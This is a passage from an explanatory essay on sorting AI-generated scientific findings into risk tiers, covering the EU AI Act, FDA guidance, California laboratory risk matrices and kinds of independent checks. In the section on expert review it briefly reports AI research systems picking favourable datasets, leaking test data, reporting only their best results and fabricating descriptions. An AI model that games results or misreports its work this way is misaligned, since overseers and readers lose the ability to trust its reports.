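The European Commission's *AI Act* bans the top group outright. It lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The ninth prohibition, which covers AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, took effect in December 2026. High-risk systems are legal but have to meet requirements on matters such as risk management and documentation. A third group has transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with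 a machine. The Act places no specific duties on the remaining systems, whose risk it treats as minimal.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act in July 2026 but kept two ways for a system to become high-risk. Under the first, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product already needs an outside assessment. This route therefore depends on how the product laws classify a product. Diagnostic software in Class IIa is high-risk because it needs assessment by a notified body, but the same software in ordinary Class I would not be high-risk by this route. A manufacturer that puts a device in too low a class can avoid strict requirements under both the device law and the AI Act.

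The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also narrows what counts as a safety component by excluding AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The other way for an AI system to become high-risk is for its use to appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets credit and identifying people remotely by their faces. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the areas it already covers. Scientific findings are not one of those areas, so adding them as their own category would take new legislation.

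The Commission must consider eleven criteria when deciding whether to add a use. One is whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome, and the Act specifies that harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Act therefore considers reversibility separately, which the simple checking rule does not, but it does so crudely. A rash that clears up in a week and a death both count as not easily reversible, so the Commission has to distinguish them under another criterion, which concerns the intensity of the harm.

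### The exemption that providers assess for themselves

A use in Annex III does not always make a system high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
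- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. The conditions for the exemption mostly concern how much a decision relies on the AI. The Act therefore sorts systems first by what is at stake, then exempts some because they have little influence on the decision.

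The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, decides whether the exemption applies, without needing outside approval. It has to write down its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system, and hand over the reasoning if an authority asks.

Preparatory work is probably the hardest condition to judge. If an AI system summarises 200 job applications and a manager reads only the summaries, the company could describe this as preparation because the manager makes the decision. But if a summary leaves out an applicant's best qualification, the manager has no way of knowing. AI summaries of the evidence for a scientific claim raise the same difficulty, because the person who signs off on the claim may never see what was omitted.

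### Which high-risk systems need an outside assessor

Under Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, even a high-risk system may never get an independent check. Systems that are high-risk through product safety law go through the outside assessment that the product already needs. For most uses in Annex III, including exam scoring, recruitment and credit, the provider checks and certifies its own system. Biometric systems are the main exception. Their providers need an assessment by a notified body unless they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications.

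Most of those standards do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from December 2027, so the standards may still be ready in time. If they aren't, providers of biometric systems will probably have to use notified bodies.

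The high-risk group therefore contains two levels of checking. Software in a pacemaker and software that scores loan applications can both be high-risk, but only the pacemaker's software has to pass an outside assessment. Self-certification may still make a provider more careful, since an authority can ask for the documents later, but it isn't an independent check because the provider built the system and profits when it passes.

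Most of the Act's requirements may also stop applying directly to AI in medical devices. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, quotes a Commission proposal to move the device regulations to a different section of the Act's list of product laws, where most of the requirements do not apply directly. The Council reports that several governments support a single set of rules for these devices, although some want more power to add AI requirements to device law.

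### Guidance on unclear cases

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with examples, by 2 February 2026. A draft came out on 19 May, and Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) has 451 numbered paragraphs, which suggests how much interpretation one article needs. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

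Much of the draft's general approach concerns intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats the system as high-risk, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A line in the terms of service ruling out high-risk uses is not enough if the provider still sells the system for every purpose, or if its examples or marketing promote a use that it disclaims.

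In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 AI systems used in business under the draft AI Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, while the classification of the other 40% was unclear. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. An institute that has to staff a top tier could need three times as many experts at the high end of that range as at the low end.

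That result comes from one organisation and is based on a text that lawmakers later changed. The Commission's examples should settle some of the unclear cases, but the exemption in the present Article 6(3) also creates new ones, so the share of unclear systems could have risen or fallen. Device regulators have been classifying products for decades longer and still need procedures for doubtful cases. A US manufacturer that is unsure of its device's class can pay the FDA for a formal answer, and EU governments are still discussing how to make their decisions on device classes more consistent.

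### What the research exclusion leaves uncovered

An AI system built for science may fall outside the Act. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, "including their output", if they were developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development on any AI system before it goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

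If a university builds a model to predict which chemicals are toxic and uses it only for research, the AI Act's research exclusion covers both the model and its predictions. If a hospital later adopts the model to choose treatments, research is no longer its only purpose, so the exclusion should no longer apply, and medical device law may also apply.

Suppose the university publishes its predictions and a water authority uses one to set a safety limit. The authority does not operate an AI system, and the prediction isn't a medical device. The AI Act therefore appears not to require anyone to check the prediction, even though thousands of people may drink the water. Any such requirement would have to come from the law on chemicals or drinking water.

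Many scientists use general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which do not qualify for the exclusion because their developers sell them for almost any purpose. But falling outside the exclusion does not mean that the findings are checked. Analysing data for a paper is not normally a use listed in Annex III. Even if a general-purpose system counts as high-risk because of how its provider markets it, the resulting duties apply to the system as a whole, so it can meet every requirement and still produce a false theorem or a wrong toxicity estimate.

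For this reason, deleting the exclusion would do little to verify findings. It would make universities document and test their models, which could reveal how often the models are wrong, but someone would still have to decide which results to check individually.

### Why findings are harder to sort than products

A manufacturer can name a device's intended use because it designed the device for that use. A teacher, a chemist and a drug company all use the predicted protein structure from the previous section, and its authors may not have had any of them in mind. If the authors' stated purpose determined the tier, they could avoid strict checks on almost anything by labelling it "for basic research only". If every foreseeable use counted, as in the Commission's approach to general-purpose systems, many millions of AlphaFold's structures could end up in the top tier, because many proteins are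 possible drug targets. No one would have enough staff to check that many.

Device law suggests a middle option between these two, because a new use for an existing device can require a new review. If findings were regulated the same way, the regulator would classify each combination of finding and use, and would need to know when someone put a finding to a new use.

This is difficult because a finding has no single seller. Device manufacturers must register with the FDA every year, so the agency knows who makes each device, and it can seize products or go to court. A finding may involve several authors, an AI developer, a journal and a database, and thousands of people may repeat it. Few of them earn money when someone relies on it, so they have little reason to pay to have it checked.

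Under the AI Act, a company that makes an existing system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the duties of a provider. A similar rule for findings could legally require anyone who puts a finding to a more dangerous use to check it again first. It would work best for companies that already answer to a regulator. It would do little about an AI-generated claim that a common food supplement prevents dementia, because the people acting on that claim would be individual shoppers.

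Faulty findings are also much harder to withdraw than faulty products. A manufacturer can recall a device, and a provider can disable an AI system. Retracting a paper leaves in place the studies that built on it, the decisions people have already based on it, and the copies in later models' training data. No one has a general duty to collect reports of a finding's failures, whereas European manufacturers must collect such reports for their devices. A regime that copied the device tiers without this follow-up would be weaker than the original. It would need stricter checks before release, or at least a register of important users to warn about errors.

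New findings also lack the close predecessors that most new devices have. A device without a predicate is Class III by default, and the FDA can work this way because it receives only about 70 De Novo requests a year. arXiv receives tens of thousands of papers a month, and most of their authors presumably think they have found something new. Treating every new finding as high-risk until someone shows otherwise would mean checking everything strictly.

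Comparison with earlier findings might still work where an AI system produces thousands of similar results, such as structures for one family of proteins, but it would establish less than it does for devices. An infusion pump that closely matches a reliable one will probably be reliable too. A predicted structure can be wrong even if the same model got a similar protein right, because each prediction is a separate claim about the world. Earlier results can provide an error rate for that type of finding if someone has checked enough of them. A category based on the method and the field could therefore supply an estimate of *p*, but *L* would still have to come from the particular use.

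## Sorting by scores for consequence and reliance

A second sorting method rates each use of an AI output separately. Whoever plans to use the output rates how much harm a wrong decision would do and how much the decision relies on the AI, and the two ratings together set the tier. The same predicted protein structure can get low ratings from a teacher and high ones from a drug company. However, someone has to judge every use anew, whereas a device manufacturer can usually look up a category.

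### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 works this way. It asks the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, to take seven steps:

1. State the question that the AI model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that bears on the question.
3. Rate the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible in that context.
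5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. It combines reliance, which the FDA calls model influence, with decision consequence. The sponsor rates the two independently, so the consequence rating does not depend on the model. It covers how severe and how probable the harm would be if the sponsor answered the question wrongly, whatever method it used.

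The FDA's first example is Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. Earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to send low-risk participants home, using an AI model to identify them from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values. The model would be the only basis for the choice, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment, so consequence is also high. Together, these ratings make the model risk high.

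Drug B is an injectable medicine that comes in multidose vials. An AI system checks the fill level of every vial from images. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the AI alone does not determine whether a batch goes on sale. The FDA therefore rates the AI's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

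How much the sampling protects patients depends on how many vials an error affects. Suppose the manufacturer measures 20 vials per batch. If a faulty nozzle underfills half the vials and the AI misses it, the sample will almost certainly include some of them. If only 1% of the vials are underfilled, the sample has an 82% chance of including none. The low influence rating is therefore much easier to justify for the first fault than for the second.

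The examples stop at step 3 because the FDA thinks the right evidence depends on each drug programme's details. It may request very little for a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may request everything on a long list, including the model's design, the origin of its training data, and its performance on test data that the developers kept separate. If a person will work with the model, the tests should measure how well the two perform together. The FDA sets no pass mark and encourages sponsors to discuss their plans with it early.

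For Drug A, the earlier trials would be good evidence because they monitored everyone, including the people the model would have sent home. But many participants are needed. If the model rated 300 of them as low-risk and none had the reaction, the true rate among such people could still be about 1%.

If the evidence falls short at step 7, the sponsor can test the model more rigorously, add data, introduce safeguards, change the modelling approach, or revise or drop the planned use. It can also lower the model's influence by bringing in other kinds of evidence. This makes sense when the other evidence could overturn a wrong answer from the model, as a blood test after dosing might for Drug A. But it also gives a sponsor who wants a lower rating a reason to overstate how much the other evidence counts.

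The FDA adapted the first three steps from ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for physics-based models of medical devices. These steps also work well for AI models, because the stakes of a decision do not depend on the kind of model behind it. But an AI model's performance can change when new data differ from its training data, so the FDA recommends monitoring and retesting some models for as long as they remain in use.

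The guidance does not cover drug discovery, so an AI-generated claim that a compound will block a disease protein gets no rating, however many laboratories build on it. If the claim is wrong, patients have some protection because the drug must still go through trials, but other researchers who rely on it have none.

In terms of the checking rule, consequence corresponds to *L*, and influence to the chance that an error affects the decision. Neither rating measures the error rate *p*, which the sponsor does not have to establish until step 4. That order suits a new model with no track record. But a model that errs once in a thousand cases gets the same initial rating as one that errs once in three, and the rating also ignores the cost of a check.

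### A scoring system for environmental laboratories

The FDA leaves both ratings to judgment. A subcommittee in California has tried to replace that judgment with calculation in a draft for environmental laboratories, which test samples such as drinking water. Its parent committee, the Environmental Laboratory Technical Advisory Committee (ELTAC), advises the state's accreditation programme. The draft is not binding. According to ELTAC (2026), the subcommittee has meetings scheduled into January 2027, and the full committee must then vote on any final action.

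The draft, published by the California Water Boards, scores severity from 1 (negligible, such as formatting text) to 5 (critical, such as releasing invalid data). It scores reliance from 1 (isolated, where the laboratory occasionally asks for advice but does not keep it or use it for decisions) to 5 (automated, where the output triggers actions with little or no independent review). Multiplying the two scores gives the tier.

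| Score | Tier | Some of the minimum controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | Guidance on approved uses, an accountable user |
| 3–5 | 2 | Documented purpose, basic tests, human review |
| 6–9 | 3 | Formal risk assessment, harder tests, staff training |
| 10–16 | 4 | Quality assurance approval, independent verification, audit trail |
| 17–25 | 5 | Full validation and ongoing monitoring, or a ban if these are not feasible |

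Drafting a laboratory procedure for expert review scores 3 × 2 = 6 and goes in Tier 3. Calculating the concentrations that a laboratory will report scores 4 × 4 = 16 and goes in Tier 4. The subcommittee also proposes that human review should lower the score only if the reviewer is independent, technically competent and able to detect the relevant failure, so a manager who skims the output and finds it plausible would not count.

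Multiplying the scores gives an odd result when severity is critical and use is isolated. The score is 5 × 1 = 5, which puts the use in Tier 2. A tool that automatically formats meeting agendas also scores 5 (1 × 5), so both need the same minimum controls. Tier 2 requires human review but not independent verification, which starts at Tier 4.

An output that nobody uses for a decision could not cause a laboratory to release invalid data, so it should not be given a severity of 5 and then discounted because nobody relies on it. The more worrying case is an analyst who asks a chatbot which preservative a water sample needs, keeps no record, and acts on the answer a week later. The laboratory may have scored this use as isolated because nobody planned to rely on it.

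Mandatory escalation rules override the score in some cases. A use goes in Tier 4 or higher if the AI handles raw analytical data, performs reportable calculations, alters regulated records or uses confidential client information, among other triggers. It goes in Tier 5, or the laboratory bans it, if the AI can, for example, release results or override a failed quality check on its own. A reportable calculation that scored 4 × 2 = 8 would therefore move from Tier 3 to Tier 4. But severity alone doesn't trigger escalation, so the question about the preservative would stay in Tier 2.

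### Four answers for one task

The California document also contains three other schemes, apparently because several people contributed proposals that the subcommittee has not yet reconciled. The schemes differ on peak integration, in which a laboratory measures the area under a peak on an instrument's chart to calculate how much of a chemical is present.

| Scheme | Basis for sorting | Result for peak integration |
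|---|---|---|
| Severity × reliance | 5 × 4 = 20 | Tier 5, possible with full validation |
| Closeness to reported data | Interprets raw data | AI banned |
| Two questions | Has access to client data and affects data quality | High risk |
| Five-question worksheet | Total of 11 points | Tier 3, the highest |

The first two schemes also conflict over calculations. The first lets AI calculate reportable concentrations under Tier 4 controls. The second bans AI from any calculation on raw instrument data, including the calibration curves that convert an instrument's signal into a concentration, and requires qualified staff to do these calculations. A laboratory could try to reconcile the two by letting AI work only on data that people had already processed, but the draft does not draw that distinction. Until the subcommittee chooses, a laboratory's choice of scheme could matter more than how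 carefully it applies that scheme.

The worksheet adds up the scores from five questions about the impact of a failure, how easily staff would notice it, and what backups exist. Each answer scores at least 1 and Tier 1 ends at a total of 5, so a single "medium" answer moves a task into Tier 2. A task with the worst score on both impact questions and the best on the other three totals only 9, which is still Tier 2. Adding scores lets good backups offset a dangerous failure, much as multiplying lets low reliance offset critical severity.

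In the scheme based on closeness to reported data, a task moves up a tier if an assessor could not reconstruct what the AI did, and it defaults to high risk if nobody can independently reproduce or verify the output. These rules are useful because laboratories can often tell whether they apply more confidently than they can estimate harm.

### Sorting by research task

The table by Nee and colleagues assigns research tasks to four levels in advance instead of scoring them. Grammar and formatting are low-risk. Moderate-risk tasks include code completion, algebra and sorting through literature, and the researcher must verify sources, test individual pieces of code and record the software environment. High-risk tasks include choosing models, deciding which data to exclude and constructing proofs. These require checking by an independent method or expert, a full record of where everything came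 from, and tests designed to break the result. Authors must also disclose more about their use of AI at each higher level.

The fourth level, "unacceptable without redesign", covers invented citations, autonomous decisions that nobody reviews, and uploading confidential manuscripts to unauthorised systems. The researcher must stop, contain and report any exposure, and repeat the analysis from trusted inputs. Unlike the other levels, this one partly describes failures. A researcher can't put invented citations in a tier beforehand, because nobody plans to use them.

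A researcher can apply this table in seconds, and two researchers will probably agree on the level more often than they would on a severity score. The table also classes excluding data as risky, even though it may take only one line of code. However, the levels don't depend on what anyone will do with the result. Code completion is moderate whether the code draws a chart for a lecture or calculates a dose for a patient, and a proof of a minor lemma is high-risk even if a proof checker could verify it in seconds. The levels reflect how easily a task goes wrong better than how much harm would follow, so they would work best alongside a separate rating of consequence.

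### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

The FDA and California schemes are both risk matrices, grids that turn two ratings into a risk level. Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. Different users may also give the same risk opposite ratings.

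*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's simplest case, a grid with two rows and two columns. As an invented example, suppose a chance of error below 50% and a loss below $500,000 each count as low. A finding that is low on both has a low risk rating, and one that is high on only one has a medium rating.

| Finding | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Matrix rating | Average loss |
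|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% (low) | $850,000 (high) | Medium | $42,500 |
| B | 45% (low) | $450,000 (low) | Low | $202,500 |

The matrix rates A above B, although B's average loss is almost five times as large. For both findings, the chance of error (as a fraction) and the loss (in millions of dollars) add up to 0.9, so the chance falls as the loss rises. If every finding fitted this pattern, every medium-rated finding would have a smaller average loss than every low-rated one. The matrix would then put every pair of one medium-rated and one low-rated finding in the wrong order, which is worse than tossing a coin, since that would get half of them right. Such a pattern is plausible for scientific findings because people tend to take more care over work where a mistake would be serious.

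A real military standard has the same weakness. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The standard would arguably give both leaks the top frequency rating, but because it treats an ounce as negligible, it ranks the weekly spill higher, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

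Krisper also objects to multiplying the scores at all. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, reports in its summary of a review of 30 papers that even the order of the products can depend on how someone numbers the levels. With the California scores, for example, a critical, isolated use scores 5 × 1 = 5 and a minor, routine use scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the minor use ranks higher. If 1 meant the worst level and 5 the mildest, the same uses would score 1 × 5 = 5 and 4 × 3 = 12. A lower score would then mean more risk, so the critical use would rank higher.

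The errors can be large enough to put uses in the wrong tiers. Suppose each step in severity multiplies the loss by ten, from $1,000 for negligible to $10 million for critical, and a laboratory acts on a wrong output 1% of the time in isolated use and always in automated use. The average loss per wrong output is then $100,000 in a critical, isolated use and $10,000 in a minor, automated one. The California scores place the first use in Tier 2 and the second in Tier 4.

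Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains which grids Cox found to avoid the worst errors. They meet three modest requirements. Every risk at the top level must be larger than every risk at the bottom level, a small increase in both scores must not move a risk straight from the bottom level to the top, and equal risks should get the same level as far as the grid allows. Only one three-by-three grid with three risk levels meets all three. It assigns the bottom level to everything in the lowest row or column, the top level to the corner where both scores are highest, and the middle level to the rest.

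That grid would rate Drug B low, because the AI's influence is in the lowest band. That band starts at zero, so it includes uses where the AI barely affects the decision and the average loss is close to nothing. The FDA's medium rating breaks Cox's rules but seems better, since rating a dangerous finding too low usually does far more harm than rating a harmless one too high.

### Escalation rules, irreversible errors and ranges

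Some of this criticism matters less for tiers than for rankings. A laboratory with enough staff to check everything in Tier 4 needs each finding to be on the correct side of the tier's boundary, but it does not need to know which Tier 4 finding is most dangerous. In practice, matrices may place findings on the correct side more often than Cox's example suggests.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. The more severe infections were generally rarer, as in Cox's example, yet the matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones. They found a misranking only after generating extra cases from a curve fitted to the data. But the test is only mildly reassuring, because the largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest and the real data contained no high risks. They conclude that a matrix should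 inform decisions but not determine them.

Escalation rules deal with errors people can foresee. A rule that critical severity always means Tier 4 or higher would easily close the gap in the California scores. It would change only one of the 25 cells, because a critical use with a reliance of 2 already qualifies with a score of 10. Broader rules take more staff time. Under the current draft, any AI that uses confidential client information needs Tier 4 controls, even software that transcribes a client meeting. If many harmless uses trigger a rule like that, the upper tiers fill up and staff have less time for the dangerous ones.

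Matrices can also underrate irreversible errors. The California severity scale mentions whether people can easily correct an error, and the FDA's consequence rating covers severity and probability, but both frameworks combine these ratings with reliance, so low reliance can lower the score of a harm that nobody can undo. Applying the reversibility test described earlier before any scoring would prevent this, at least where the AI output could change the decision. For Drug A, the sponsor might then have to keep everyone in hospital until the model had correctly classified a set number of participants.

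Logarithmic scales, on which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below, can also reduce misranking, and Levine (2012) recommends them in *Improving risk matrices*. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, for example, one level of likelihood runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year. If both scales rise in tenfold steps, people should add the level numbers instead of multiplying them, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Two risks can still be misranked if their totals differ by one, but not if they differ by two or more.

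Such scales can be hard to read. In two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (*How People Understand Risk Matrices*) found that matrices did not always communicate risk better than plain text. People understood the matrices better when the numbers in the labels rose as steeply as the underlying scale.

Krisper would replace matrices with ranges of real quantities. Suppose an output has a 1% to 10% chance of being wrong, a laboratory has a 5% to 50% chance of acting on a wrong output, and the loss would be $1 million to $20 million. The average loss is then somewhere between $500 and $1 million. The $20,000 check from the earlier worked example is worth making when the average loss exceeds $25,000, so these estimates are too wide to show whether to make it, and a single score would have hidden that uncertainty.

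The three quantities are unlikely to all be at their extremes together, so Krisper recommends a simulation that draws values from each range many times and shows how often the loss exceeds any given amount. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, argues that even people in a hurry should avoid a matrix and use either a very simple calculation or open expert judgment, which at least does not look more objective than it is. That is probably too strict for a laboratory that uses AI dozens of times a day, mostly for trivial tasks. A quick score is good enough to identify trivial uses such as grammar corrections, and the laboratory can use ranges only for uses that fall near a boundary or could cause critical harm.

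## What counts as an independent check in each tier

Sorting findings into tiers helps only if each tier requires checks that can find the errors that matter there. Every kind of check misses something, and a laborious check can miss errors that a quick one catches. The rules must therefore specify which checks count and who may carry them out.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks eight kinds of check by how hard it is for a wrong result to pass. Proof checkers come first, then tests a computer can run, then physical experiments and simulators. Human experts come sixth because authors can mislead them, and an AI model's own opinion comes last. One project may need several checks. When an AI system runs a telescope, for example, later observations test its choice of target, but nothing in the process tests its interpretation of a spectrum.

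The main options for checking a finding, roughly from lightest to strictest, are:

| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Contradictory numbers, bad algebra, invented references | Missing information, false but consistent data | Under $1 to about $50 a paper |
| Random samples | A high error rate in a batch | Most of the individual errors | Cost of one check × sample size |
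| Expert review with logs and code | Selective reporting, unsuitable methods | Anything the records leave out | Hours to days of expert time |
| Reanalysis | Coding mistakes, results that depend on one choice | Faults in the data | Analysts' time, but no new experiment |
| Replication | Faulty data, chance results | Mistakes that both laboratories make | Often weeks, sometimes years |
| Formal proof | Any invalid step | A formal statement that differs from the claim | Little, once the proof is in a formal language |

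### Automated tests and random samples

A program can check whether percentages add up to 100, whether both sides of an equation have the same units, and whether a reference exists. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, built a more ambitious system, Skepthical. AI models pick out a paper's main claims, then computer algebra tests the equations, Python code tests the numbers, and a model reads the cited papers to check whether they support the claims they are cited for.

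A fabricated table can pass such tests if its columns add up. Tests that ask authors to explain themselves are also easy to defeat. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* cites an experiment at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, in which an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist but accepted made-up justifications.

Random samples are useful when an AI system produces many similar findings. Mo imagines a biology laboratory whose AI suggests 10,000 variants of a compound, 1% of which rely on quirks in the dataset rather than real biology. If the laboratory tests 100 of them at random, it has a 37% chance of finding none of the faulty ones. Testing 300 reduces that chance to about 5%, but on average the laboratory still finds only three of the 100 faulty ones.

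Checkers can therefore use a sample to judge whether to trust a batch and to get the error rate *p* for the checking rule. A sample provides little evidence about any particular compound outside it, so sampling is a poor choice where one wrong finding could injure someone. The checker has to draw the sample, because a claimant could pick results already known to hold up.

### Expert review with logs and code

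Experts who see only the finished paper can miss serious faults. Mo cites a study of two AI systems that carry out research and write papers. The systems picked favourable datasets, let test data leak into training, misused performance measures, and reported only the best of many results. Reviewers could easily overlook these faults in the papers and needed the logs and code to detect them.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes similar trouble with a system that extends a published paper and writes up the results. An automated reviewer gave the system's papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 3.30 for the best earlier system. The developers had access to everything the system did, but they still list fabricated descriptions among the problems that were difficult to detect.

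Many claimants don't release the necessary records. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution logs that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. A tier that required logs would exclude most of these systems today. Compliance should be fairly easy, though, since software can record what an agent does. The records also have to be complete. When the agent described earlier left four planned experiments out of its launch schedule, a reviewer would have needed the original plan to notice the omission.

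Experts disagree even when they have good records. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. This disagreement suggests that one committee's approval is fairly weak evidence, but it does not measure how many errors the committees missed, because they also judge novelty and importance. Thorough review is also slow. According to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026), checking a dense proof line by line can take a reviewer days.

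### Reanalysis and replication

In a reanalysis, a separate team writes its own analysis of the original data. Rerunning the claimant's code takes less work but repeats any mistakes in it. Mo cites a study in which 35% of AI-written code was less robust than human-written code, mostly because it lacked checks for unusual cases. Such code can produce a wrong number without an error message. A separately written program probably won't have the same fault, unless both teams used the same AI model to write their code.

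Reanalysis can also show how much a result depends on judgment, as it did when pathologists reread the dioxin slides and counted different numbers of tumours. It can't detect a contaminated sample or a badly calibrated instrument, because both teams use the same data.

Replication can find those faults because another laboratory collects new data. The main drawback is often the delay. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that a model can answer a question in seconds, while the measurements needed to support the answer may take weeks. The result can also be hard to interpret, because a failed replication does not by itself show which laboratory was wrong. In a large project that Mo cites, only 36% of psychology studies replicated with statistically significant results.

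A successful replication can repeat a shared mistake. Ding and colleagues mention that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, and that how it had identified them later came under scrutiny. A second laboratory using the same identification method might have confirmed the same mistakes. For high-stakes findings, it is probably safer for the second laboratory to use a different method as well as new data.

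*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* offers a way to compare checks that differ in both price and quality. It divides the cost of a check by its decisiveness, a number between 0 and 1:

effective cost = cost ÷ decisiveness

If decisiveness is the chance *d* that the check catches an error, the effective cost is also the average loss at which the check becomes worthwhile under the checking rule. The $20,000 check that catches 80% of errors has an effective cost of $25,000. A $2,000 simulation that catches only 5% has an effective cost of $40,000, so it is worse value despite being a tenth of the price. But a low effective cost does not make a check sufficient. A $500 test that catches 30% of errors has an effective cost of under $1,700, but the 70% it misses is too many for a finding that could kill someone.

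### Formal proof and the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, the strictest check can be one of the easiest to run. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take about 197 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported computer checks that confirmed both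 this proof and a later 76,000-line version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Outsiders ran these checks, so people can accept the result without trusting Claude or Anthropic. Ding and colleagues stress that a proof checker takes few resources to run and rejects invalid steps regardless of the arguments made for them. But a checker does not test whether the formal statement means what the claimant says it means.

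The zeta function takes complex numbers as input. The Riemann hypothesis is that wherever the function equals zero, apart from certain well-understood cases, the real part of the input is exactly ½. Suppose someone wrote a formal version that covered only inputs with a real part greater than 1. The function is never zero there, so the statement would be trivially true. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but that proof would not be evidence for the Riemann hypothesis.

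A person therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, and check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. This is far less work than reading the proof. Many mathematicians know how a famous conjecture should be stated. An AI-generated theorem with several new definitions needs more care, because only a few specialists may be able to spot a subtle mismatch between the formal statement and the intended claim.

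Because the check takes so little work, a journal could reasonably require it even for harmless lemmas, as long as AI can translate proofs into Lean easily. Outside mathematics, the check can't verify everything a finding depends on. Someone could formally prove that a dosing formula keeps a drug's level in the blood below a dangerous limit, but the proof would assume that the body behaves as the equations describe. Testing that assumption still requires measurements on patients.

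### How well AI finds errors in papers

An AI model could do much of the work that these checks now require of people. A laboratory can easily meet two of the conditions for an independent check by choosing a model that did not produce the finding and gains nothing if the finding is accepted. The model must also find enough errors that the producer would have missed.

Recent AI systems detect errors much better than older figures suggest. *The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, says that current AI finds only 21% of errors in manuscripts. Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's Paper Assistant Tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 faulty equations or proofs that had led to corrections or retractions. The tool, which splits a paper into parts and uses more computing on the difficult ones, found 26 of the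 errors, while a single request to the model Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16. Part of the improvement on older scores comes from a more lenient grader, which accepts an error described in different words.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, November 2026) reports a test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst system found 30. Refine.ink, a commercial service, found 57 at about $50 a paper, including some that the others missed. Together, the systems found 93. The other seven were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that every measure and exclusion was reported, and no system flagged the possibility that some had been left out.

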